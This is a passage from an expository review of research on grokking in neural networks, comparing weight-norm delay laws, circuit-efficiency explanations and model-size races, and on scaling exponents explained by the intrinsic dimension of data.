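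The March experiments with weight decay are more informative because they let us compare the law with a simpler rule that ignores the norms. Under the simpler rule, the delay is a constant divided by the weight decay λ, so delay × λ should be the same at every weight decay. If the law is right, dividing delay × λ by the logarithm of the norm ratio should give a steadier figure. Truong and colleagues report this adjusted figure as 625, 530, 447 and 434 for weight decays of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying the logarithms back in gives roughly 1,210, 1,260, 1,070 and 990. The largest figure is 44% above the smallest with the adjustment and 27% above it without, so including the norms made the fit worse in this experiment.

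The March procedure forecasts the delay before the network groks. It fits a curve to the norm over the 100 steps after memorisation and uses the level at which the curve flattens out as V_target. This isn't circular, but the forecasts were off by 34.6% on average and overestimated the delay in 57 of 60 runs. All 60 runs had the same settings, and their delays varied by only about 19% around the mean, so guessing the average of a few earlier runs would have given an error of about 15%. The procedure would be more useful at a new setting, where there are no earlier runs to average, and it most needs testing there.

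### Calibrating on one setting

In May, Truong and colleagues replaced the norm after grokking with a fixed threshold. They used ten runs with η = 0.001, λ = 1 and modulus 97 to set two constants: a correction of 0.252 to the theoretical rate, and a V_target of 2,501, the median squared norm at which these networks reached 50% accuracy on unseen sums. They then measured only V_mem in each new run.

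At the calibration setting, V_mem is about 11,900 for the one-layer transformer. The rate is 2 × 0.252 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.000504 per step, and ln(11,900/2,501) is 1.56, so the formula gives just under 3,100 steps. Three runs at this setting took about 2,800 steps. The formula had to come close to this figure because its constants come from the same setting.

The measured rate depends partly on the curve used to fit it. At the same learning rate and weight decay, the March experiments gave 0.00141 per step, nearly three times the May rate. The set-ups differed a little, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of curve. The March fit used a curve that levels off at a floor, while the May fit used a straight line through ln V, which gives a lower rate when the norm is approaching a floor. Truong and colleagues later fitted both kinds of curve to the same one-layer runs, and the curve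 with a floor gave a rate almost twice as high.

The law's predictions for the 26 held-out runs are off by 17.7% on average. A simpler rule, a constant divided by ηλ, ignores the norm and can be tested on the same runs. With a constant of 3.1, which matches the law's own prediction at the calibration setting, the rule misses the published medians by about 20% on average. With 2.8, the constant suggested by the observed delay, it misses by about 26%. The comparison is rough because the published figures are medians for each group of runs, counted from the start of training. It also slightly favors the simple rule, since medians smooth out variation between individual runs. So the norm seems to help, but most of the law's accuracy comes from dividing by the learning rate and the weight decay.

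The law helps mainly when weight decay is weak. For λ from about 0.1 to 0.4, the simple rule with 3.1 gives delays that are 24–37% too short, while the law's errors are 15–23%. Networks with weaker weight decay memorise with larger weights, which the law takes into account. When λ is 0.5 or above, the simple rule does about as well as the law or better.

The error rose only from 17.7% to 18.0% when Truong and colleagues added runs of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without a transformer's attention mechanism. However, four of the ten calibration runs were already MLPs, which weakens this evidence of transfer.

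Changing the modulus is a harder test, and the law does badly on it. The table shows the results of Truong and colleagues' formula for the norms they measured at each modulus, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1 throughout.

| Modulus | V_mem | Delay from the law | Delay from 3.1/(ηλ) | Median step at which networks grokked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 7,290 | 2,120 | 3,100 | 8,100 |
| 67 | 8,930 | 2,530 | 3,100 | 4,800 |
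| 89 | 11,490 | 3,030 | 3,100 | 2,900 |
| 113 | 14,140 | 3,440 | 3,100 | 2,600 |

Under the law, larger moduli should take longer, but they take less time. The rule that ignores the norm is closer at every modulus except 89, where the two predictions barely differ. Truong and colleagues report an error of 67% at modulus 53 and suggest that the threshold depends on the size of the task. It does, but accounting for this doesn't fix the prediction. With the threshold of 1,203 that they measured at modulus 53, the formula still gives only about 3,600 steps.

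Their own regressions also support this. Across runs, the learning rate and the weight decay each gave a very close fit (R² of 0.98 and 0.99), but the norm ratio had an R² of 0.08, so it accounted for 8% of the variation. The March correlation of 0.91 would correspond to 83%. The two figures are compatible if the March correlation mostly reflects the modulus, the only setting that changed in that experiment.

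Manir and Rupa (2026) unintentionally provided an even harder test in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, also with AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The delay averaged 50,800 steps over five runs. For the May law to give this number with its calibrated rate, V would have to shrink by a factor of about 130 billion. Their network was wider, but the more likely reason for the long delay is that it trained on only 20% of the possible sums, compared with 40% in the May experiments. Grokking takes longer with less data, and the formula represents the amount of data only indirectly, through V_mem.

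Manir and Rupa also show that the delay can vary widely between runs that differ only in their random seed. Of five such runs of a two-layer MLP, four grokked after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth did not grok within the budget of 400,000 steps. A formula calibrated on one of these runs could not have predicted the rest well.

### Holding the norm fixed

All of these comparisons leave open whether the norm causes the delay or just changes alongside whatever does. The experiments in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a June 2026 paper by some of the same researchers, address this directly. From a point after memorisation, the researchers rescaled all the weights of an MLP after every step to hold its norm at a chosen multiple of the critical value. On addition modulo 59, the median times to grok over 16 runs were:

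| Norm held at | Steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 × critical | 1,492 |
| 1.00 × critical | 4,077 |
| 1.15 × critical | 13,426 |
| 1.30 × critical | 27,925 |

Each increase up to 1.15 roughly tripled the time, and the last one doubled it. The weight decay was the same in every row, so this is good evidence that the norm affects the timing. But networks held above the critical norm still grokked, and those held below it did not grok almost at once. Both results contradict the delay formula and the idea that networks grok when their norm falls to the critical value.

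Freely trained networks grok at a consistent norm because grokking at higher norms, though possible, is so slow that weight decay shrinks the weights long before it happens. At the critical norm, grokking takes only a few thousand steps, so the network groks before weight decay shrinks the weights much further.

Rescaling the weights thousands of times doesn't explain the delay, because a network held at exactly its critical norm took about as long as one trained freely. Larger weights also make each update relatively smaller, but this doesn't seem to explain the delay either. Updates are relatively smaller by only about a third at the highest norm in the table than at the lowest, so a somewhat higher learning rate should make up for the difference. Yet raising the learning rate eightfold at the highest norm only cut the time from 27,925 steps to 16,893.

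The paper goes too far in claiming that no weight decay could bring a freely trained network to the high norms in the experiment. The comparison behind this claim used only weight decays of 1 and above. The paper also reports that networks with a weight decay of 0.3 grok at a norm of 63, the norm in the third row of the table, so ordinary training can reach slow, high-norm states. This doesn't undermine the main result, because the experiment changed the norm without changing the weight decay.

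The exponential curve's fitted exponent was 7.92 at modulus 41 and 7.07 at modulus 71, with two other moduli in between. The value from modulus 41 predicts that a network at modulus 71 needs 10.8 times as long at 1.15 as at 0.85, compared with 8.3 times using that network's own exponent. This is decent agreement for a calibrated constant, but it doesn't extend to other architectures, because a small attention network had an exponent of about 15. Each modulus also needs its own critical norm, which comes from a network that has already grokked.

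### The freezing experiments

The June results change the interpretation of an experiment in the May paper. Truong and colleagues took six networks that had just memorised their training sets and either froze the weight norm or switched off weight decay. None of the six grokked within 30,000 steps, while all three unmodified networks did. They concluded that the norm has to shrink before a network can grok.

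If the delay grows exponentially with the norm, the frozen networks may have just needed more time. Their norm was about 2.2 times the threshold. Extending the June curve that far would give a delay several thousand times longer than at the threshold, so 30,000 steps would be far too few. In June, the small attention network, held at 1.15 times its critical norm, also seemed unable to grok after 30,000 steps, but it grokked at about 74,000.

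This reading is plausible but unproven. Nobody has held a norm above 1.3 times the critical value and waited long enough, and the curve was already flattening at that point. The architecture also matters. The transformer in the May experiments used LayerNorm, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, so the size of the earlier weights has little effect on the output. In June, holding any single group of weights at a high norm in a network with LayerNorm delayed grokking by at most a factor of two. In three of the six May runs, the norm wasn't frozen, since without weight decay it was free to grow.

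In three of the May runs, Truong and colleagues tried a milder intervention, multiplying all weights by 0.9 at memorisation and letting training continue. This lowers V by 19%, so by their formula the network should have grokked about 420 steps earlier. The median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 later. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but the June results were similar. Rescaling the norm once, to anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3 times the critical value, left the time to grok within about 15% of normal, because the norm soon drifted back. Starting with small weights, as *Omnigrok* suggests, didn't speed up grokking in these networks either.

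Truong and colleagues explain the result of the 0.9 experiment by saying that the weights must also change direction, which shrinking them all equally doesn't achieve. They measure the angle between the current weights and the weights at memorisation, and find that it is about 47° when the networks grok at modulus 97. In their theory, the sine of the minimum angle is M/(2G√V_mem), where M is how far the outputs must move to correct enough wrong answers and G is how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. They estimate M at 800, G at 11 and √V_mem at 109, and report a sine of 0.73, which matches the observed 47°. But 800/(2 × 11 × 109) is 0.33, which gives a minimum of about 19°, so the observed angle is compatible with the predicted minimum but doesn't match it.

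The calibrated version of this formula is much more accurate. If we treat M/(2G) as a constant and fit it at modulus 89, the formula predicts an angle of 47.2° at modulus 97, where the measured angle was 47.8°. Fitted at modulus 53, it predicts 43.5° at modulus 113, where the measured angle was 44.3°. This is the most accurate out-of-sample prediction in the three papers, but it gives how far the weights turn before the network groks, not how long that takes.

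### Thresholds and growing norms

Other researchers have also found that networks grok at similar norms. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Manir and Rupa trained five networks of the same width and found that the typical size of a weight at grokking varied by 14.5%. In a comparison with one run per network, networks with two different activation functions (the nonlinear step in each layer) grokked at identical norms, although one took 6.9 times as long as the other. Networks with the same threshold can therefore reach it at very different times, so a threshold alone can't explain a delay. The threshold also changes with weight decay. In the June experiments it was 49, 55 and 63 for weight decays of 3, 1 and 0.3, so it has to be measured again whenever the weight decay changes.

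Some networks also grok while their norm grows, and the June paper lists several cases. Satvik Golechha (2024) observed grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm increased. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) induced grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights, and the norm often rose as the network generalised. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) found that a sparse subnetwork generalised faster than a dense network with the same norm.

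These cases rule out the size of the weights as a general explanation of grokking, but they don't contradict the March paper's theorem that the norm must be larger at memorisation than after grokking. That theorem assumes ordinary weight decay and a shrinking norm. Other explanations, such as theories of competing circuits, give the norm a less direct role.

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) describes 2025 work by Notsawo and colleagues in which training with any of a broad class of penalties first minimises the loss and then enters a phase governed by the penalty. That phase lasts for a time proportional to 1/(ηλ), where λ is the strength of whichever penalty is used. We would therefore expect the best-supported part of the delay law, the division by ηλ, even if the relevant quantity were sparsity or rank, so it can't show that the norm is the right thing to measure.

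### A case where the delay can be derived

Xu and colleagues prove that grokking occurs in ridge regression, where weight decay is the penalty on large weights. They use gradient descent from random starting weights to train a model with more weights than training examples. They show that the model fits the training data early, but its test error stays high long afterwards before eventually becoming small. Choosing a small enough weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long.

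The reason is easiest to see in their warm-up case, where the correct answer is always zero. The training examples cover only some directions in the space of weights. Gradient descent quickly brings the weights in those directions close to zero, and the training error disappears. In the remaining directions the data exert no pull at all, so the random starting weights stay there and spoil the predictions on new examples, until weight decay shrinks them by a fraction ηλ per step. The test error depends on the squares of these weights, which gives

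delay ≈ ln(E_start / E_good) / (2ηλ)

where E_start is the part of the initial test error that comes from the uncovered directions and E_good is the error that we count as good. If ηλ is 0.001, a hundredfold drop takes about 2,300 steps.

This has the same form as the law for neural networks, but none of its inputs depends on when the model groks. The training rule determines the rate, the starting weights and the distribution of the data determine E_start, and we choose E_good, so we couldn't correct a wrong prediction by adjusting a constant. Xu and colleagues also experimented with neural networks, where the delay depended on the training settings in qualitatively the way their theory predicts. But a network that learns new features doesn't have a fixed set of uncovered directions, so nobody can yet calculate E_start for a transformer learning modular addition.

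Notsawo and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before It Happens*, use oscillations early in training to predict whether a network will grok later, without any theory of the norm. The measurement comes well before the outcome, so it can't be circular in the way that a slope fitted up to the moment of grokking is. But, as Truong and colleagues point out, the method doesn't predict how long the delay will be.

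## Grokking explained by competing circuits

Some researchers explain grokking by what the weights compute instead of how large they are. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 does the addition. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and memorised those within about 1,400 steps, but it took roughly 10,000 steps to get the rest right.

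The network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency k, it turns the number a into the angle 2πka/113 and does the same with b. Trigonometric identities then give the sine and cosine of the two angles' sum. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score, called a logit, which it builds from terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, so the network adds terms with several frequencies. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five terms have equal weight, the right answer scores 5, while an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

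When Nanda and colleagues deleted these five "key frequencies" from the outputs, the network did no better than chance. Deleting everything else lowered its test loss by 70%. Four more networks trained with different random seeds used the same method, but each had its own set of three or four frequencies.

### Two losses that need the finished network

Nanda and colleagues then applied two new measures to earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the key frequencies in the outputs. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when they delete the key frequencies. A network that has only memorised its training sums hardly uses these frequencies, so its excluded loss stays low. Excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on them.

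Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. These measurements count against an earlier suggestion that training moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. If that were so, we would expect excluded loss to stay flat until test loss dropped.

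But nobody could have drawn these curves at step 5,000, because the key frequencies come from the finished network and differ between seeds. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, researchers typically derive such progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages.

Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that avoids most of the problem. It computes excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and takes the largest value, and the curves look broadly similar. Using it still requires knowing that the network will add by combining angles. That knowledge also came from fully trained networks, but it carries over from one run to the next.

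Even this variant doesn't forecast when the network will grok. A rise in excluded loss shows that the circuit is forming, but not how close it is to complete. All five networks finished memorising at around step 1,400, then grokked at different times. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general threshold for predicting when grokking will occur.

### Why one circuit replaces another

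Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, suggest why training replaces a solution that already fits the training data. They use "circuit" loosely to mean a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits, and assume there are two kinds, one that memorises and one that generalises. Larger logits for the right answers lower the training loss, but they usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm, and the more efficient circuit should end up stronger. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to form, the network will memorise first and grok later.

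Vikrant Varma and his colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with two fixed look-up tables whose strengths changed during training. The simulation produced a grokking curve when the generalising table was more efficient and slower to learn, but not when they removed either condition. However, they made that table slow by choosing a small starting value for it, so they in effect chose how long the simulated delay lasted. They say the simulation isn't a quantitative prediction. In a 2024 interview with the podcast AXRP, Varma said that the theory is mostly about the state in which a network ends up, and doesn't explain why the generalising circuit develops more slowly. So, unlike the delay laws based on the weight norm, it isn't meant to predict how long grokking takes.

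The explanation does predict which circuit the network should end up with for a given amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store every new training example, so it needs more norm as the dataset grows. A generalising circuit already gets new examples right, so the norm it needs stays the same. Suppose a generalising circuit needs a norm of 30 to produce a certain logit, while a memorising circuit needs 20 for 500 examples, 30 for 1,000 and 40 for 2,000. The critical dataset size is then 1,000, and a network trained on more examples than that should eventually grok. With fewer examples, the memorising circuit needs less norm. This assumes that memorising takes less norm than generalising for very small datasets, which is plausible because a handful of answers takes little to store.

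### Measuring the two costs

Varma and colleagues measured how much weight norm each kind of circuit needs to produce a given logit, using networks where they expected to find only one kind. For memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, which contain no pattern to learn. For generalisation, they trained on large data sets and checked that the trigonometric pattern accounted for more than 95% of the size of the outputs. In both cases, they varied the weight decay, the number of examples and the random seed, and recorded the weight norm and the logit of the correct answer.

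As predicted, the norm for a given logit rose with the number of examples in the random-label networks and stayed flat in the generalising ones. These measurements are independent of grokking, since they use neither its timing nor the amount of data at which it stops occurring.

The measurements rely on random-label networks being a good stand-in for the memorising part of an ordinary network, and the parameter norms varied considerably between seeds. Varma told the AXRP podcast that treating the two circuits as separate is "completely unrealistic", because they share many weights, but that the theory still makes good predictions.

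### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If there is a critical training set size, a network that has grokked should stop generalising when it continues training on fewer examples than that. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued on subsets of between 390 and 1,494. With the smallest subsets, the networks still got their training examples right, but their accuracy on the other sums fell to almost zero. With larger subsets they kept generalising, and the transition was sharp, as the theory predicts. The networks saw no new examples, so this differs from the common case where a network forgets an old task while training on a new one. A theory that explains grokking only by the time the weights take to shrink doesn't obviously explain why a network would go back to memorising.

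The theory also predicts that the strength of weight decay shouldn't affect where this change occurs, because the critical dataset size depends only on which circuit is more efficient. This was probably the riskiest prediction, since one might expect stronger weight decay to protect the generalising circuit. But the accuracy curves for different weight decays almost coincided for modular addition and most of the other tasks tested.

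An earlier result from Nanda and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Varma and colleagues' theory. With modulus 53 and about 840 training examples, their networks never generalised at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. They guessed that so few examples are easy to memorise, so it takes stronger weight decay to favour the generalising circuit. In Varma and colleagues' theory, stronger weight decay can make networks generalise sooner but doesn't determine whether they generalise, so the networks trained with a weight decay of 1 should have grokked eventually. Nobody has reported training them long enough to test this.

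Their last prediction concerns data sets close to the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient. The network may then settle on a mixture of the two and reach only moderate test accuracy, which they call semi-grokking. A mixture is favoured if the logits grow more slowly than the square of the weight norm, and a single circuit if they grow faster.

The theory doesn't determine which case applies, so Varma and colleagues say it doesn't strictly imply semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised fully with more training. The theory would have been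 consistent with no network semi-grokking, so this result supports it less than ungrokking does.

### Where the critical size comes from

In principle, we could calculate the critical size from the two measured costs by finding the number of examples at which their curves cross, then check whether ungrokking starts there. Varma and colleagues don't report this calculation. They chose data sets slightly larger than their "best estimate" of the critical size for the semi-grokking experiment, but don't derive that estimate from the costs.

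The figures they do discuss come from test accuracy, which is the outcome to be explained. Retrained networks reached about 70% accuracy with 800–1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. They conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

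The theory's fit to the location of the transition is circular, because the theory would have fit a collapse at 300 examples or at 5,000 equally well.

The theory did predict, without a fitted constant, that a transition would exist. It ruled out a gradual decline in accuracy, a drop that moved with the weight decay, and networks that kept generalising on any subset. Predicting the location precisely would be difficult because the costs vary so much between seeds, but even a rough range from the cost curves would have been a real forecast.

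### Grokking without weight decay

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report networks that grok without weight decay, with a growing norm and with less data than the critical size. They used knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns from the output probabilities of a trained teacher network. The teachers had grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113, and the students learned the same operation modulo 107. The students generalised after training on 25% or even 20% of the possible problems, with or without weight decay. Networks without a teacher failed to generalise at either fraction, even after 30,000 training steps at 20%.

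Singh and colleagues say that this disproves the need for a falling norm. It adds to the earlier cases of grokking with a growing norm, but it is weaker evidence against the efficiency theory. The student gets information about a generalising solution from the teacher, so the labels alone don't determine which circuit the student learns. We would also expect the norm to grow without weight decay, since training keeps increasing the logits whichever circuit the network uses. A direct test would compare the norms of memorising and generalising networks that produce equal logits.

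The students' training sets were also probably not below Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size. With modulus 107, 20% of the sums is about 2,290 examples, more than in any of the 200 semi-grokking runs, some of which generalised fully. The 25% threshold that Singh and colleagues use may partly reflect how long they were willing to train. Manir and Rupa's transformer grokked on only 20% of the sums modulo 97, but took about 50,000 steps.

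Other researchers had already seen grokking without weight decay in ordinary training. Varma and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that this makes their explanation incomplete, but they don't think it makes the explanation incorrect. They speculate that gradient descent has some other tendency to favour the generalising circuit, which adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why grokking gets slower with less weight decay but doesn't always disappear. However, until somebody measures this tendency separately, a defender of the theory can assume it is as strong as any result requires.

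### A race between memorising and generalising

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, compare how quickly networks memorise and generalise, rather than how much norm each solution needs. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of all modular division problems. Some small networks generalised without delay, while larger ones memorised first. Song and Ye suggest that memorisation speeds up more than generalisation as networks get bigger, so networks above a certain size memorise before they generalise.

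Memorisation time is the number of epochs (passes through the training data) a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels. Generalisation time is the number it needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen division problems. They predict that grokking begins at the size where the two times are equal, and compare this with the smallest size at which all ten seeds produce a delay, however short. Near this size the delay is often only a few epochs. With modulus 97 an epoch is ten steps, so much of what they count as grokking involves a far shorter delay than the thousands of steps reported in other studies.

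For ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, and grokking typically began at a size 32% below the prediction. Only the memorisation time is an independent measurement, as Song and Ye acknowledge, because the generalisation time comes from the same accuracy curve as the delay. The delay is the time between a network fitting its real training data and generalising. The prediction compares almost the same moment of generalisation with the time to fit random labels. The high correlation therefore mainly shows that the time to fit random labels is a good guide to the time to fit real ones. Networks probably fit real labels somewhat faster because they can use the pattern in them, which would explain why grokking begins below the predicted size.

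Song and Ye also tested their account on moduli they hadn't used for fitting. They fitted a formula for each of the two times to the original ten primes, then extended both formulas to larger primes. The table shows the sizes at which the formulas cross and compares them with the sizes given by a power law fitted to the ten original onsets, which doesn't use the two times. All sizes are in thousands of parameters.

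| Modulus | Onset from the two formulas | Onset from the power law | Observed onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 710 | 340 | 740 |
| 151 | 760 | 350 | 790 |
| 157 | 930 | 400 | 560 |
| 163 | 1,200 | 450 | 790 |
| 167 | 1,550 | 480 | 2,450 |

The formulas come much closer to the observed onsets at moduli 149, 151 and 167, but the power law comes closer at 157 and, by a smaller margin, at 163. The two times may therefore improve the predictions, but five moduli are too few to be sure. The observed onsets are also rough, since they come from ten network sizes and five seeds per modulus. At modulus 149, a separate experiment with ten seeds found consistent grokking at only about 440,000 parameters, which is closer to the power law's prediction.

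Unlike the power law, the formulas also imply that no network of any size should grok consistently above a modulus of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), because the two times they predict no longer cross. At moduli 193, 197 and 199, Song and Ye found no size at which all ten seeds had a delay, as predicted, but they found five such cases at 173, 181 and 191. When they measured the two times directly at six moduli from 173 to 197, the times crossed at all six. Consistent grokking became rarer, but apparently not because the times had stopped crossing.

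Song and Ye describe these comparisons as retrospective. The constants came only from the smaller primes, but the analysis wasn't fixed before the results were known. The prediction also has to be recalibrated for each training setting. When they varied the weight decay, the typical gap between the predicted and observed onset ranged from 30% at a weight decay of 1 to 78% at 0.01.

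## Scaling exponents explained by the dimension of the data

The outcome to explain in a scaling law is the exponent α, which is about 0.08 for some language models and about 0.5 for some image classifiers. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) propose that α depends mainly on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a data point. Photographs of a cup on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but if only the angle changes, their intrinsic dimension is 1.

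Suppose the data lie on a d-dimensional surface, and a network divides this surface into cells and approximates the correct answer by a linear function in each. Networks with ReLU activations, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, do compute functions made of linear pieces. Covering the surface takes about s^(−d) cells of width s, and the number of cells a network can adjust independently is roughly its number of parameters, N. Halving the width therefore takes 2^d times as many parameters.

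A linear approximation to a smooth function is off by an amount proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, behaves in the same way once we subtract the part that no model could remove. Since s is proportional to N^(−1/d), the loss falls as N^(−4/d), and

α ≈ 4/d

If d is 8, for example, α should be 0.5. Halving the width of the cells takes 256 times as many parameters and makes the loss 16 times smaller, and 16 is the square root of 256. The dimension can also be calculated from the exponent. GPT-style language models have an exponent of about 0.076, so d should be 4/0.076, or about 53. On its own, this calculation is circular, because any exponent would have given some dimension.

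The derivation puts an upper limit on the loss, so it shows only that α is at least 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan expect α to equal 4/d when the function has no special structure that makes it easier to learn.

### Measuring the dimension

Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge that the theory would be "tautological" for real data without an independent measurement of d. To measure it, they run data through a trained network, record the activations in its final hidden layer, and find each point's two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than x times as far away as the first with probability x^(−d). The median ratio of the two distances is therefore 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for d = 2, 1.09 for d = 8 and 1.008 for d = 90. In high dimensions, a tiny change in the distances therefore causes a large change in the estimate of d. In tests on artificial data, the method was fairly accurate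 up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimated d above that.

Unlike reading d off the loss curve, this calculation doesn't use the loss. It also needs only one trained network, whereas measuring α takes a series of them. But d still depends on training, since a network keeps the features that help with its task and discards others. Earlier work had found that better image classifiers have lower-dimensional final layers. Good training might therefore lower d and raise α together, even if the argument about cells were wrong. Within a series of networks, the choice of network matters little, since the estimate of d grew by only about 10% from the smallest to the largest.

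### Where the exponent matches 4/d

The best evidence comes from experiments in which a "student" network learns to imitate a random "teacher" network. The experimenters choose how many inputs affect the teacher's output and can generate unlimited data. Sharma and Kaplan used teachers with 2 to 19 inputs, and 4/α was close to the dimension they measured in the students.

The number of inputs is more independent than the measured dimension, but it agreed less well, with a slope of 5.48 against 1/α instead of the predicted 4. Sharma and Kaplan suspected that random teachers don't make full use of their inputs, so they generated 5,000 teachers and kept the least linear one. With teachers chosen this way, the slope fell to 4.61. The selection didn't make the fit circular, because they selected for nonlinearity and not for the exponent. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural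 Scaling Laws*, later used the number of inputs directly, from 2 to 9, and found a close match to 4/d for both model size and training-set size.

Two further tests would have been hard to pass by luck. The first used a loss equal to the error raised to the power p instead of squared. The same derivation then gives α = 2p/d, and the exponents followed this formula for a teacher with d ≈ 7. The second trained a student on the sum of the outputs of several teachers with separate inputs. A student can learn each teacher separately, so α should depend on the largest dimension among the teachers, not the total. With three three-input teachers, the measured dimension was about 9, but 4/α stayed near 3, as predicted.

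However, the second result also lets a defender of the theory explain away an exponent higher than 4/d by saying that the data must have separate components. This explanation is empty unless someone identifies the components beforehand.

Sharma and Kaplan also report confirming the theory's implication that the logarithm of the size of the largest network in the power-law range should be proportional to d. The teachers' outputs contained no noise to end the power law, so Sharma and Kaplan used the size at which the loss reached 0.006. But if the loss is c × N^(−α), the logarithm of that size is ln(c/0.006)/α. Apart from changes in c, this confirmation repeats the match between 1/α and d, so it adds less evidence than it seems to.

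For CIFAR-10, Sharma and Kaplan report a good match with small convolutional networks, but even the smallest of these overfitted, which makes the error in α hard to judge. Other groups, using stronger networks, had measured an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate and a dimension of about 8. These values fit 4/d, but they come from different studies. The power laws were less clear on three other image collections. When Bahri and colleagues compared training-set exponents with dimension on standard image data, they called the relationship "less clear" than for teachers and students.

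*The Geometric Wall* (2026) also supports the importance of dimension in a different kind of model, the sparse autoencoder, which re-describes a network's internal activations using a few features from a large dictionary. On artificial surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature alone for 9%. In Gemma 2 9B, a real language model, dimension and curvature varied together too closely to separate their effects.

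### Where only the inequality holds

For GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, Sharma and Kaplan measured a final-layer dimension of at least 90, compared with the 53 that the exponent implies. The observed exponent of 0.076 satisfies the inequality because it is above 4/90, or 0.044, but so would any other exponent above 0.044. Sharma and Kaplan say that a match "would have been more exciting" and don't know whether the gap comes from the network, the data or the theory.

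*Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues, 2026) tested the relation in a case where physics gives the dimension in advance. The networks predict squared amplitudes, which determine how likely a particle collision is to have a given result. With three outgoing particles, the squared amplitude depends on 3 × 3 − 4 = 5 variables, so the exponent should be at least 0.8.

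The exponents for training-set size were between 1.73 and 1.93. For network size, the exponent was 1.00 with 10,000 training examples and 1.85 with 100,000. It fell below the bound, to 0.60, only with 100 examples, which Bahl and colleagues attribute to the lack of data. Their final-layer measurements correctly gave d as five for networks with at least 10,000 parameters and enough data. Using the formula to calculate d from the exponent would have given the wrong answer, since an exponent of 1.85 implies about 2.2 dimensions.

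### Exponents fixed by theory

Bahri and colleagues distinguish two regimes. In the variance-limited regime, either the data far outnumber the parameters or the network is very wide for its data. The network is then close to what it would be with infinite data or width, and the remaining gap in loss comes from random fluctuations. Their variance is proportional to 1/D for D training examples, or to 1/width. Doubling the data therefore halves the gap, and the exponent is 1 whatever the dimension of the data.

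This prediction has no fitted constant, and it held for several data sets, architectures and loss functions. For the width experiments, Bahri and colleagues also calculated the infinite-width loss separately instead of choosing a value that made the power law fit. But these experiments used networks of about 1,000 parameters or training sets of about 100 examples, far from the conditions in which people train useful models.

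Those conditions are closer to the resolution-limited regime, where more data or parameters let the network distinguish finer details of the data surface. In this regime, the exponent depends on the surface's dimension, d. Bahri and colleagues prove only that the exponent is at least 1/d, under mild smoothness assumptions, and argue that 4/d is typical for functions made of linear pieces.

For linear models, a kernel's spectrum can replace the dimension. The spectrum is the same set of variances that determines the kernel error curves in double descent. If the i-th largest variance is proportional to i^(−(1+a)), the loss falls with exponent a. For a smooth kernel on a d-dimensional surface, a is at least a constant divided by d, which connects the spectrum to the dimension. An advantage of the spectrum is that anyone can compute it without training a network.

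Bahri and colleagues also tested whether the exponent depends on the labels or the images. When they merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader ones, the exponent for training-set size didn't visibly change, but adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images had a strong effect. They conclude that networks may mostly learn the structure of the images, whatever the classification task.

This is a slight problem for explanations that measure the dimension in the final layer, because that dimension is supposed to depend on the task as well as the data. If merging classes lowers the dimension d but leaves the exponent unchanged, the exponent can't equal 4/d for both tasks. Measuring d before and after the merger would show whether this happens.

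### A dimension that follows from the spectrum

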